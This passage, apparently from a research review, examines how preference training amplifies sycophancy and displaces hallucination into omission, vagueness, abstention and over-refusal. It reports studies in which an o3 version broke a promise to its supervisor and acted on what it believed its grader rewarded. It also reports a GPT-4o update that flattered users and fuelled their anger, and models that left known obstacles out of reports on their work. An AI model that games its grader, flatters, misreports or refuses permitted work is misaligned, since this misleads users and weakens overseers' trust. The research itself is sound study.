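Researchers have studied one bias of this kind in detail. Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved when optimisation against a reward model increases it. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let p be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with the user, let m₁ be the average of e^(r/β) over those answers, and let m₀ be its average over the answers that correct the user. Then training changes the share that agree by

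p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀)/M

where M is the average of e^(r/β) over all the starting model's answers. (Shapira and colleagues write β for the inverse of the β used here.) Sycophancy rises exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. If the starting model always corrects the user, p is zero and nothing changes.

The theorem applies to any trait, including error. In the legal example, p is 0.6, m₁ is about 202, m₀ is 148 and M is 180, so the share of wrong answers rises from 60% to 67%. This happens even though the wrong answers have an average reward of 0.1, compared with 1.0 for the correct one, because the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring answers. A developer who compares only average rewards could therefore conclude that training will reduce errors when it will increase them. When training is very light, comparing the averages does correctly predict whether errors will rise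 or fall.

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. If the reward model fits reviewers' preferences exactly, the gap in average reward has the same sign as the average, across these pairs, of the logarithm of the odds that reviewers prefer the agreeing answer. Corrections can therefore get a higher average reward even when reviewers choose agreement most of the time. For example, if reviewers choose agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs but only 2% of the time in a tenth, the average logarithm is slightly negative, so the reward model favours correction on average.

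To see how common such gaps are, the researchers added a user's wrong suggestion or objection to factual questions. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of n answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts as n grew, and less common on the rest. So the same reward model can make a model more truthful on most questions while strengthening a misconception on others.

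Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of every answer that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase is

λ = β · log(m₁/m₀)

when m₁ is larger than m₀, and zero otherwise. They proved that, of all models no more sycophantic than the starting one, this penalty gives the one closest to the ordinary RLHF result. In the legal example, a penalty of just 0.06 on wrong answers would bring errors back from 67% to 60%, but nearly all of them would now be subtle.

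Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with their penalty, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The penalty is hard to apply in practice because a program has to recognise agreement, which people often express indirectly, and somebody has to know which of the users' beliefs are false. An audit could supply some of that knowledge, since reviewers can record whether the question contained a mistake.

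### Deference before any feedback

If sycophancy came mainly from reviewers' preferences, models that had never received feedback should show little of it. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested this on 13 saved versions of five open models, from pretrained to released. They asked each version multiple-choice questions it could answer correctly and added a line suggesting a wrong option.

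Every pretrained model already deferred to such suggestions, and gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. Yao and colleagues chose ten pairs of suggestions and checked which suggestion in each pair moved the model more. The result was the same for the pretrained and released versions in 196 of 200 cases. Merely mentioning an option raised its probability by at least half as much as the professor's endorsement did, so some of this effect isn't deference.

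A different weakness appeared only after later training. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models mostly kept their answers, while the released models often dropped correct ones. Preference training did not always make this worse. In one family, the version trained only to imitate example answers abandoned its answers most often, and DPO then reduced the problem. In another, the problem grew at each stage.

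Later training also made the models much more certain of their answers, with only small gains in accuracy on three of the four test sets. A more certain model changes its answer less often when the prompt contains a wrong suggestion, which can look like resistance to sycophancy. But it is also less likely to change a wrong answer when the user is right.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, reached a different conclusion about pushback. Across 741 saved versions of 30 models, they found that both deference and giving way to objections usually appeared before post-training. In one model, both rose sharply when developers added instruction-style text late in pretraining. Post-training then raised or lowered the amount, typically by about 11 percentage points. The studies may conflict because they used different tests. Yao and colleagues challenged correct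 answers the model had chosen, while Huang and Cai wrote the model's first verdict themselves, mostly on moral questions. A pretrained model may abandon a verdict written for it more readily than one it produced itself.

The theorem describes how training multiplies a tendency that the starting model already has, so these measurements don't contradict it. But they make it unsafe to blame reviewers for all the sycophancy in a released model, or to expect better reviewers to remove it. Huang and Cai also found that models trained from the same base are sycophantic on different questions. Using the preference-trained version of one 8-billion-weight model to predict which questions that model would be sycophantic on removed 85% of the remaining error, while using a sibling trained from the same base removed only 19%. Cases of sycophancy flagged in one model may therefore miss most of another's.

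### When users became part of the reward

Shapira and colleagues expect the bias to be worse when the person who asks the question also rates the answer, because that person may share the misconception in it. They haven't tested this, but OpenAI has trained on such ratings. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, with a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

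Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none flagged sycophancy, and no test before release measured it. OpenAI followed the users' feedback and released the update. By Sunday 27 April it could see the problem, and it changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

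OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the effect. This fits the theory well, but the update also changed ChatGPT's use of memory and added newer data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no results for the model without the ratings. It is clearer why the checks failed. User ratings helped train the model, and approval from the same kind of users helped justify its release, so a bias in that approval would have affected both the training and the decision to release.

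OpenAI said it would start treating problems such as hallucination and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when user tests look good. Until then it had mostly used its hallucination tests to track progress.

### Models that follow their grader

A model can learn to favour rewarded answers without knowing anything about its grader. If trained for long enough, it may also form beliefs about what its grader wants and act on them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training and were saved at different stages of reinforcement learning.

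They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. In one set, the automatic grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other set reverses these preferences. They then gave the model a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and could finish only by breaking the promise.

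| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader wants the task done | Broke the promise: grader wants honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's rate was already close to 87% before it read any of the documents, so they didn't teach it to break promises. It mostly stopped once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though, in the same documents, OpenAI's leadership did not. A similar pattern appeared in a task about falsifying reports. In tests of harmless coding style choices, the late version also sided with the grader more than the early one did, while its choices between users, leadership and the law changed comparatively little. The trend was strong on some tasks and uncertain on others.

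Højmark and colleagues studied automatic graders and didn't measure hallucination. But if a model responded to human reviewers in the same way, it might take care only over the claims it predicted they would check, and guess at the rest. Auditors who later checked the same kinds of claim would then mistake good behaviour under review for a general improvement. Reviewers could make their checks harder to predict by varying what they check and by keeping descriptions of their methods out of training data.

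### What might help

Chandna and colleagues' rerun is the best support for showing reviewers the evidence, since accuracy rose substantially only when the passages were complete. But they restored the passage to the model and the reward model together, so we can't tell what either change would have done alone. Reviewers also need time to read the evidence. The readers in Wen and colleagues' study had the passage, but most people would have needed far longer than three minutes to read all of it, and the trained model sometimes quoted selectively from it. Showing reviewers the relevant paragraph along with the text around it would help.

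Asking users to rate an answer some time after they receive it should catch errors that have consequences. A lawyer who gives a thumbs-up to an invented court decision may find out a week later that it doesn't exist. But a user who never discovers the mistake will be just as satisfied a month later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The statement reported no results.

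**Using experts who have time to check.** In Wen and colleagues' control, rewarding actual correctness made the models more accurate and their errors less misleading. A modest improvement in checking can reverse the direction of training. In the legal example, 30% of reviewers looked up the decision. If 40% did, and the rest behaved as before, only 47% would choose the fabrication. At β = 0.2, subtle fabrications would then make up about 30% of answers after training instead of 67%. Experts can't check every answer, but a developer could send them the comparisons that ordinary reviewers find hardest to verify. The GPT-4o case suggests that the developer also needs to give weight to experts' doubts when the ratings look good.

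Raising β, the weight of the KL penalty, from 0.2 to 1 in the legal example reduces errors from 67% to 50%, but raising it further brings blatant fabrications back. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty affected the gold score much as stopping training early did. For a given distance from the starting model, it raised the small reward model's score without improving the gold score, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings. A stronger penalty can therefore keep a model from going far past the peak, but it can't correct what the reviewers reward. The reward model's score can't show where the peak is, because it keeps rising after the answers have begun to get worse.

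## Where errors go when one kind is suppressed

A developer who finds that reviewers reward length or confident wording can subtract points for those traits, and can penalise a known kind of hallucination in the same way. Training then pushes the model towards other behaviour that scores well, which may be no better than the behaviour it replaced.

### Seven places to look

If feedback has stopped the legal assistant from inventing decisions like Dellarosa, it has to write something else on the questions where it used to invent one.

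| Where the error goes | What the assistant might do | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention | Say it found no decision, although one exists | The share of questions it declines, and how many of those the old version got right |
| Omission | Name a real decision but leave out that a higher court overturned it | A list of necessary facts that an expert writes before seeing the answer |
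| Vagueness | Say that courts have sometimes excused late claims | The number of checkable claims per answer, with ratings of how specific they are |
| Irrelevant true claims | Explain how appeals courts work | The share of supported claims that don't help to answer the question |
| Errors on unaudited topics | Invent statutes, which the reviewers never checked | The error rate on random requests from outside the audited topics |
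| Overconfidence | Drop "this may not apply" from a doubtful answer | A comparison of stated confidence with how often the answers are right |
| Refusal of harmless requests | Decline to discuss a passenger's legal options at all | The share of ordinary, permitted requests that it refuses |

Claim precision can rise while any of these gets worse. Filler raises it, as with the biography that drifted into describing garden design, and it doesn't measure what an answer leaves out. Prompt revision can also move errors around, since a new prompt often breaks some answers while fixing others.

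Some of these changes are worth accepting. The user loses very little if the assistant declines a question it would only have guessed at. A developer has to look at what the old version did on the same questions to tell such improvements from displaced errors.

### Removing one bias from a reward

Length, confidence and politeness are each partly a sign of quality; longer answers, for example, often contain more information. A reward model learns to score these traits as proxies for quality, and because they tend to occur together, changing one can change another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a developer removes a single proxy from the reward. Reward bias substitution occurs when training shifts to a correlated proxy instead.

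A typical correction starts from a set of stored answers, which they call the audit distribution. The developer fits a linear formula that predicts each answer's reward from its traits. If φ is the trait to remove and g is its coefficient in that formula, the corrected reward is

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − g · φ(x, y)

When the developer refits the formula to the same stored answers, the coefficient of φ is zero and the other coefficients are unchanged. The algebra guarantees this, so a check for the bias on those answers will always pass. But training produces new answers, for which the old formula may not hold, and the model still earns points for the other traits. For example, under a length penalty, dropping "I'm not certain, but" shortens an answer and may also earn points for sounding confident.

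Lamparth and colleagues classify the outcomes by comparing a model trained on the corrected reward with one trained on the original.

| True quality of the answers | Other unwanted traits stay the same | Another unwanted trait changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

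Contaminated success is the easiest of these to mistake for a cure, because the answers are better overall. The outcome can also depend on which stored answers the developer used to estimate g, so the same method could succeed with one set and cause a substitution with another.

### One audit, two outcomes

A small example shows why stored answers can't settle which outcome has occurred. Suppose a reward model gives 1.2 points to an invented decision, 1.1 to a misquotation of a real one and 1.0 to a correct answer. The developer subtracts 1 point from invented decisions and trains two different starting models at β = 0.2. In the exact solution of the RLHF objective, the shares would be:

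| Starting model and kind of answer | Before training | Trained on the original reward | Trained on the corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: invented decision | 40% | 64% | 1% |
| A: misquotation | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A: correct | 60% | 36% | 99% |
| B: invented decision | 40% | 56% | 1% |
| B: misquotation | 40% | 34% | 76% |
| B: correct | 20% | 10% | 23% |

The correction fixes model A. Model B also gives more correct answers, but most of its answers are now misquotations. If a misquotation does twice the harm of an invented decision because lawyers are less likely to catch it, the total harm from B's answers rises by about a quarter. The reward models are the same for A and B, so any test that uses them to score a fixed set of stored answers gives the same result for both.

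Lamparth and colleagues proved a more general version of this. They constructed four starting models with identical scores on the stored answers but different outcomes: a success, a contaminated success, a substitution and an overcorrection. Even knowing the true quality of every stored answer wouldn't help predict the outcome, because it also depends on how often the starting model writes each kind of answer. The stored answers only show how the reward model scores each kind. The theorem proves that such starting models exist, but not how often a developer will encounter one.

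They also proved that a developer can tell the outcomes apart by measuring true quality and the other unwanted traits in answers from both trained models. In practice, they recommend a short training run, or picking the highest-scoring of several answers, with at least two starting models from different families. The developer should track at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Even then, a good result rules out substitution only into the traits the developer measured.

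A hallucination audit avoids part of this problem if reviewers check new answers from the retrained model. A regression set does too, if the new model answers the stored prompts again. But graders who look only for invented decisions will pass model B.

### Shorter answers, more confidence, less accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues tested the idea in real training by using reinforcement learning on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta model. They subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer and did four training runs each at λ = 0, 4 and 8.

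| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open quiz questions | 56% | 41% |

Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty must have caused the change. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and exam scores would have thought the penalty worked.

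The reason accuracy fell is less clear. Lamparth and colleagues think training shifted from length to confidence, which fits their point that a length penalty discourages hedging. But shorter answers may also leave the model less room to work towards the right one. That would reduce accuracy more on open questions than on multiple-choice ones, and would produce errors even if the model had no incentive to sound confident.

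Correlated traits don't always replace one another, either. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to people who had described a personal dispute online and whom other users had judged to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after allowing for the model and the prompt. In the training experiment, the length penalty had no significant effect on how often the model changed its answers to agree with users, although this correlation suggested that it might increase sycophancy.

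### Thirty published remedies

The researchers also tested a published correction for length on five reward models. When answers to all prompts were pooled, it cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But choosing an answer depends on how the reward varies among answers to the same prompt. By that measure, on a set of general requests, four of the five corrected models favoured shorter answers, and three of those were more biased towards short answers than they had been towards long ones. With one reward model, the correction lowered the accuracy of the highest-scoring answers to school arithmetic questions by 3.6 points.

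They then reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these comes from the researchers' own retests. Another twelve reported better answers after training or selection, but not what happened to a stated set of other unwanted traits. The other thirteen didn't measure true quality at that stage. None of the 30 measured how confident the resulting answers were.

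Lamparth and colleagues conclude that none of these works reported enough to establish a clean success. Many of the methods may still work well. For example, the correction that failed with one reward model in a retest could still be useful with others, and the twelve works with better answers do show a benefit. The survey shows that researchers rarely look for substitution, so it is hard to say how common it is.

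### From length to hallucination

Length isn't harmful in itself, and a penalty on it affects true and false answers alike. A penalty on hallucination can be much more selective. If it applies only to false answers, then in the exact solution of the RLHF objective, all unpenalised answers to a prompt become more likely by the same factor, including correct answers and unpenalised errors such as model B's misquotations. The total share of errors can't be higher than without the penalty, but harm can still increase if the remaining errors are more serious.

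In practice, penalties are less precise. A reward model that learns to penalise answers with volume and page numbers will mark down real citations along with invented ones, much as a length penalty does. Automatic graders such as VeriScore make similar mistakes when they reject supported claims.

The length result therefore applies most directly to feedback based on surface features, and least to feedback that compares each claim with its source. Developers also can't use it to predict which trait will replace hallucination. Penalising length might favour confidence, but penalising false claims could just as easily favour hedging, abstention or saying less.

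### When the model makes fewer claims

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B, with rewards for both factual accuracy and caution. For short questions, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one 0, and a refusal 0.1. Under this rule, answering earns more on average than refusing whenever the chance of being right exceeds 10%.

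A long answer earned 1 point only if a grader found support for every claim. The researchers subtracted up to 0.2 points for formatting faults and up to 0.2 for too little detail. The penalty for too little detail was probably too small to keep answers detailed. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, a five-claim answer is entirely correct 77% of the time and a 20-claim answer 36% of the time. Even if only the short answer is penalized, and by the full 0.2 points, it still averages 0.57 points, compared with 0.36 for the long one.

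The models did learn to make fewer claims. The table shows claims per answer, calculated from the reported averages, for the researchers' preferred version of the training, in which the model summarises its reasoning and the grader also checks the summary. FActScore tests biographies, LongFact tests long factual answers, and FACTS Grounding tests answers to questions about a supplied document.

| Model and test | False claims | True claims |
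|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, FActScore | 11.8 → 1.9 | 4.8 → 6.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, LongFact | 2.3 → 0.4 | 20.3 → 14.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, FACTS Grounding | 1.4 → 0.3 | 7.1 → 3.9 |
| MiMo-7B, FActScore | 15.9 → 8.2 | 3.8 → 3.1 |
| MiMo-7B, LongFact | 3.6 → 1.4 | 19.7 → 14.5 |
| MiMo-7B, FACTS Grounding | 2.1 → 0.3 | 12.1 → 5.1 |

Training clearly improved Qwen's biographies, removing about ten false claims per answer and adding a true one. On questions about supplied documents, the same model lost about three true claims for every false one removed, and MiMo lost nearly four. The errors may have shifted from false claims to omissions, or the lost true claims may have been padding. To find out, someone would have to judge which claims the user needed, and the researchers' accuracy measures don't include that judgment.

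Human evaluators found that the trained Qwen model declined about 30% of the FActScore questions, and MiMo about 20%. The test counts a refusal with no claims as a fully correct answer. Qwen's share of fully correct answers rose from 5.0% to 44.2%, but if refusals account for 30 points of the 44.2%, only about 14% of the questions received a biography without errors, which is still a real gain but much smaller than the rise to 44.2%.

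The refusals could be worthwhile, since 71% of the claims in Qwen's original biographies were false. To find out, a developer could check the old model's answers to the questions that the new model declines. The results on SimpleQA's short factual questions are encouraging. Qwen's wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 13.0% and its correct answers from 2.7% to 1.8%, so the model avoided about 64 errors for each correct answer it lost. On TriviaQA, where the original model was right more often, wrong answers fell by more than half and correct answers rose from 33.7% to 45.4%.

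Scores on unanswerable questions can make a model look better than it is. Qwen's accuracy rose from 5.5% to 74.2% on a test containing only unsolvable math problems, but a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. Competition problems that have answers help check for excessive refusal. Qwen's score stayed at 62.5% on one year's problems and fell from 50.0% to 47.5% on the next year's, while MiMo improved on both. Neither model seems to have become much too ready to call a problem unsolvable.

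In MiMo's training on TriviaQA, the rate of wrong answers dropped quickly during the first 40 steps, but most of the gain in accuracy came later. A developer who stopped training when the hallucination rate levelled off would therefore have kept most of the caution but missed much of the improvement in accuracy.

### Refusing too little or too much

Reducing hallucination can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) found that edits which made Llama-3-8B more truthful also made it comply with more harmful requests. Mild edits had little effect on either behavior. The strongest edits raised truthfulness the most but left the model complying with most of the harmful requests. The researchers traced this to parts of the network that contribute to both false answers and refusals, so edits that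 reduced false answers also reduced refusals.

These edits changed the model's internal activity directly, which is quite different from training on reviewers' corrections. The researchers' fine-tuning experiments are closer to ordinary practice. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless common-sense questions raised the share of harmful requests that received unsafe answers from 0.8% to 9.2% on one test, but barely changed accuracy on TruthfulQA. When the researchers blocked changes to the features involved in refusal, unsafe answers stayed at 0.6% and TruthfulQA accuracy rose from 34.8% to 36.5%. At least in this model, the loss of safety looks like a side effect that developers can prevent without sacrificing truthfulness.

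Training a model to reject false premises could also make it reject reasonable requests. Mass General Brigham's *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts* describes how researchers at the American hospital group tested this by fine-tuning two models until they rejected 99% to 100% of requests for medical misinformation. The models didn't start rejecting reasonable prompts, and they still did well on ten tests of general and biomedical knowledge.

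In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports much less hallucination and sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Learning not to flatter might make a model too discouraging, but the two models differ in many ways, and Anthropic doesn't attribute one change to the other. Excessive refusals stayed at a similar rate, according to the card's summary as quoted in *Claude Sonnet 5 is not frontier but has its uses*, so the newer model didn't become more cautious in every respect.

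The later card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports similarly mixed results. Anthropic found that this model was less likely than earlier ones to hallucinate inputs, but somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to cooperate with misuse. This resembles the trade-off Mahmoud and colleagues found, but it is no better as evidence of a cause. When a new model is tested on dozens of measures, some will improve and others will get worse by chance or for unrelated reasons. A developer could test for a connection by training two versions that differ only in the feedback on hallucination.

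### A case where completeness held up

*KuaFu* (Hui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a large fall in fabrication with almost no loss of completeness. KuaFu, a system at the Chinese internet company Tencent, compresses long records of what users have clicked, viewed or read. A language model then answers questions about each record, such as what the user is interested in. Because compression loses detail, the model sometimes invented items to fill the gaps.

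To prevent this, the researchers trained the model with a reward that adds a bonus for completeness and subtracts a penalty for each kind of error:

reward = completeness bonus − (0.45 × fabrication + 0.24 × wrong date + 0.24 × faulty reasoning + 0.07 × missed item)

Each error term is 1 if the answer contains that error and 0 otherwise. A missed item is a false claim that the record contains nothing of a certain kind. During training, a grader compared each answer with the original, uncompressed text, so the model couldn't improve its score just by sounding plausible. If it withheld information to avoid every penalty, it lost the completeness bonus.

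On 1,000 test questions, a separate, stronger grader found fabrications in 33.5% of answers before this training and 4.5% afterwards. The share of fully correct answers rose from 56.0% to 90.0%, while about 91.5% of answers were complete, nearly the same as before. Wrong dates and faulty reasoning also became less common. The share of answers with missed items rose by 1.5 percentage points, as one would expect when training penalizes a fabrication more than six times as heavily as a missed item.

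This rise in missed items is a small displacement of errors, with about one more answer with a missed item for every 19 fewer with a fabrication. Human graders found nearly the same changes in a subset of the test answers, where fabrication fell by 28.4 points and missed items rose by 1.3 points. They agreed well with the two automatic graders (kappa between 0.72 and 0.91), so the result doesn't come only from satisfying one grader.

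The completeness score is coarser than the others. It has three levels and measures whether an answer addresses each part of the instruction, so an answer that covers every part in less detail could still count as complete. The task was also unusually easy to grade, because the grader had the whole record and anything absent from it was a fabrication by definition. A lawyer's general question about the law has no such record, and an automatic grader may fail to find evidence for a true answer. Hui and colleagues therefore show that large displacement is avoidable when a grader can check both what an answer adds and what it leaves out. Wang and colleagues also checked claims against sources, but their all-or-nothing reward made each extra claim a risk, and their models lost much more detail.

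### How known weaknesses have changed

Individual experiments can't show whether newer models have new faults in place of old ones. To look at this over a longer period, Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026, and fitted a trend to each finding. They classed a finding as expired if no more than a fifth of the original effect remained by September 2026.

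By that standard, 22 findings had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had strengthened. The finding that models invent references is among the expired ones. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and found that 55% of the cited works didn't exist. When Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the models rarely invented references, though some still did.

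One of the three stronger effects is a form of sycophancy in which a model's praise follows the user's stated preference. The other sycophancy results don't support reading this as displacement, with models learning to flatter instead of fabricate. The tendency to abandon a correct answer when challenged, which Yao and colleagues saw in released open models, no longer holds as a general trend, and neither do six of the eleven findings on sycophancy and deception. The models also come from eight developers and differ in size, data and training, so two trends that move in opposite directions needn't be connected.

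The results on other hallucinations are more suggestive. Models still invent package names and make errors in specialised fields, though less often than before, and they have improved less on these than on references. Developers may have concentrated on the errors that attracted the most attention. Or references may be easier to fix, since a program can look up whether a paper exists, while checking a claim in a specialised field often takes an expert. In either case, a low rate of invented references is a poor guide to how often a model is wrong about subjects that few people check.

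## Testing whether a feedback loop has reduced hallucination

When ChatGPT users report a factual error, OpenAI can keep the conversation and later give the same prompts to a new model. It has reported large gains on this test. But the test uses only prompts that an earlier model failed on, and that alone can make a new model look better than it is.

### What OpenAI has reported

In March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 and compared it with GPT-5.2 on prompts where users had flagged errors. GPT-5.4's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false, and its full answers were 18% less likely to contain any error. The announcement left out the error rates behind these percentages, the number of prompts and the grading method.

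Without the error rates, it is hard to say why the two percentages differ so much. If both models make the same number of claims per answer and their errors are independent, the percentages are consistent only if about 79% of GPT-5.2's answers and 65% of GPT-5.4's contained at least one error. Such high rates are plausible for prompts that had already produced mistakes. If errors were rare, the difference would probably mean that GPT-5.4 made about 22% more claims per answer, or that its errors were spread more thinly across answers.

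GPT-5.5 Instant later became ChatGPT's default model. Its headline figure was 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims, according to *OpenAI Just Fixed ChatGPT's Biggest Problem. Here's Why It Matters*, a blog post by an AI agent called FRED. That figure comes from high-stakes prompts about medicine, law and finance, so it can't be compared with GPT-5.4's 33%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses two measures for the flagged conversations: whether the new answer contains any factual error, and whether it repeats the error the user flagged. The measures are most useful together because a model can stop repeating the flagged error and still make another, for example by replacing the invented Dellarosa decision with a different invented decision.

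| Repeats of the flagged error | Answers with any error | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fall | Fall by a similar amount | The old errors have gone and few new ones have replaced them |
| Fall | Hardly change | New errors have replaced the old ones |
| Hardly change | Fall | The model has improved on other claims in the same answers |

OpenAI found that Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged errors. The gains were largest when the models had very little time to reason, so people who give them more time should expect less improvement. OpenAI also warns that error rates on these prompts are much higher than in everyday use. It has kept the test, and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card*, both published by OpenAI in October 2026, include sections on flagged cases.

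The description of the test doesn't mention whether OpenAI also trained on these conversations. OpenAI did use flagged ChatGPT answers to train GPT-4's reward models, but that isn't evidence that Astra was trained on the test conversations. If it was, the measure of repeated errors would be the less trustworthy one, because Astra might have memorised the corrections.

Neither measure captures what an answer leaves out. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models, also made substantially fewer errors on flagged conversations than the models they replaced. But on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, Sol's answers were about 45% shorter than its predecessor's and Luna's were about 35% shorter than its own predecessor's, and OpenAI found that they covered fewer of the details on the graders' checklists. If their answers to flagged prompts shrank as much, they may have made fewer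 errors partly because they said less. Astra's HealthBench answers were about as long as GPT-5.6 Sol's and scored slightly higher, so its gains are less likely to come from shorter answers.

OpenAI found that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

OpenAI has also tested models on prompts that resemble ordinary ChatGPT use, with an AI grader that could search the web. Aigazine, an AI news site, gives these results:

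| Model | False claims | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5.2's rate of false claims was 47% lower than GPT-5.1's but only 27% lower than GPT-5's, because GPT-5.1 had a higher rate than GPT-5. A developer who compares each version only with the previous one can report a large improvement when part of it only reverses an earlier decline.

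### The hallucination rate that moved after launch

In the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the GPT-6 Astra announcement. The first copies gave hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A few hours later the figures were 2% and 9.4%, and by the next evening they were back at 4.2% and 12.2%.

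An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have noise within a few percentage points, and that the company had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimates. Noise of that size matters little for a score of 60%, but it is about as large as Astra's entire hallucination rate. Astra's lead over Sol changed only from 8 points to 7.4, but the ratio between their rates rose from about 3 to nearly 5.

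Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, complained that the system card gave "barely any details" about the hallucination benchmark, not even the number of test items. That number would help readers judge whether chance could explain the change. With 500 items, for example, a measured hallucination rate of 4.2% has a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points.

The figures that changed, 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol, probably don't come from the flagged conversations. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists them under alignment. It also describes a test of misleading claims that models make about their own capabilities, on which Astra did about three times better than Sol, which is consistent with those figures. The Stanford criticism still applies to the test on flagged conversations, because OpenAI's description doesn't give the number of conversations either.

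The announcement also reports each model's best score at any reasoning setting. Picking the best of several noisy scores inflates every model's result, especially for the model whose scores vary most.

### Errors that disappear without a fix

A conversation enters the flagged set because the model got something wrong once. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model might get it right the next time. If an unchanged model makes a certain error half the time, rerunning the flagged cases will appear to fix half of them. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Spracklen and colleagues found that when models produced names of nonexistent software packages, many of those names never reappeared in ten reruns of the same prompt with the same model.

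The developer therefore has to rerun the old model as a control. If the old model repeats 48% of the flagged errors and the new model repeats 20%, the new model has removed a little over half of the errors that the old model would have repeated. Without the control, the developer would think the new model had removed 80%.

Rerunning the old model accounts for luck, but the choice of prompts is still biased against that model. Suppose models A and B are equally accurate on a set of 11,000 prompts. Each errs 90% of the time on its 1,000 weak prompts and 10% of the time on the rest, and their weak prompts don't overlap. Model A answers every prompt once, and users flag all 1,900 of its errors. Both models then answer the flagged prompts.

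| Model | Error rate on all 11,000 prompts | Error rate on the 1,900 flagged prompts |
|---|---|---|
| A, run again | 17.3% | 47.9% |
| B | 17.3% | 14.2% |

B appears to make 70% fewer errors than A, although it is no better. If users had flagged B's errors instead of A's, A would have looked better by the same margin.

OpenAI acknowledges a similar problem with the jailbreak test in the Astra card. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Earlier models did badly on the test, which OpenAI says is expected because the prompts were designed to defeat them. The flagged conversations come from users of "prior models", which OpenAI doesn't name. The comparison favours Astra if GPT-5.6 Sol wrote many of the flagged answers, but the bias should be smaller if much older models wrote them. OpenAI could measure the bias by also collecting errors that users flag in Astra's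 answers and giving those prompts to Sol.

### A hallucination rate of 89%

A model can also improve on flagged conversations and still look bad on a public benchmark. AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 difficult factual questions that models answer from memory. It defines the hallucination rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + abstentions)

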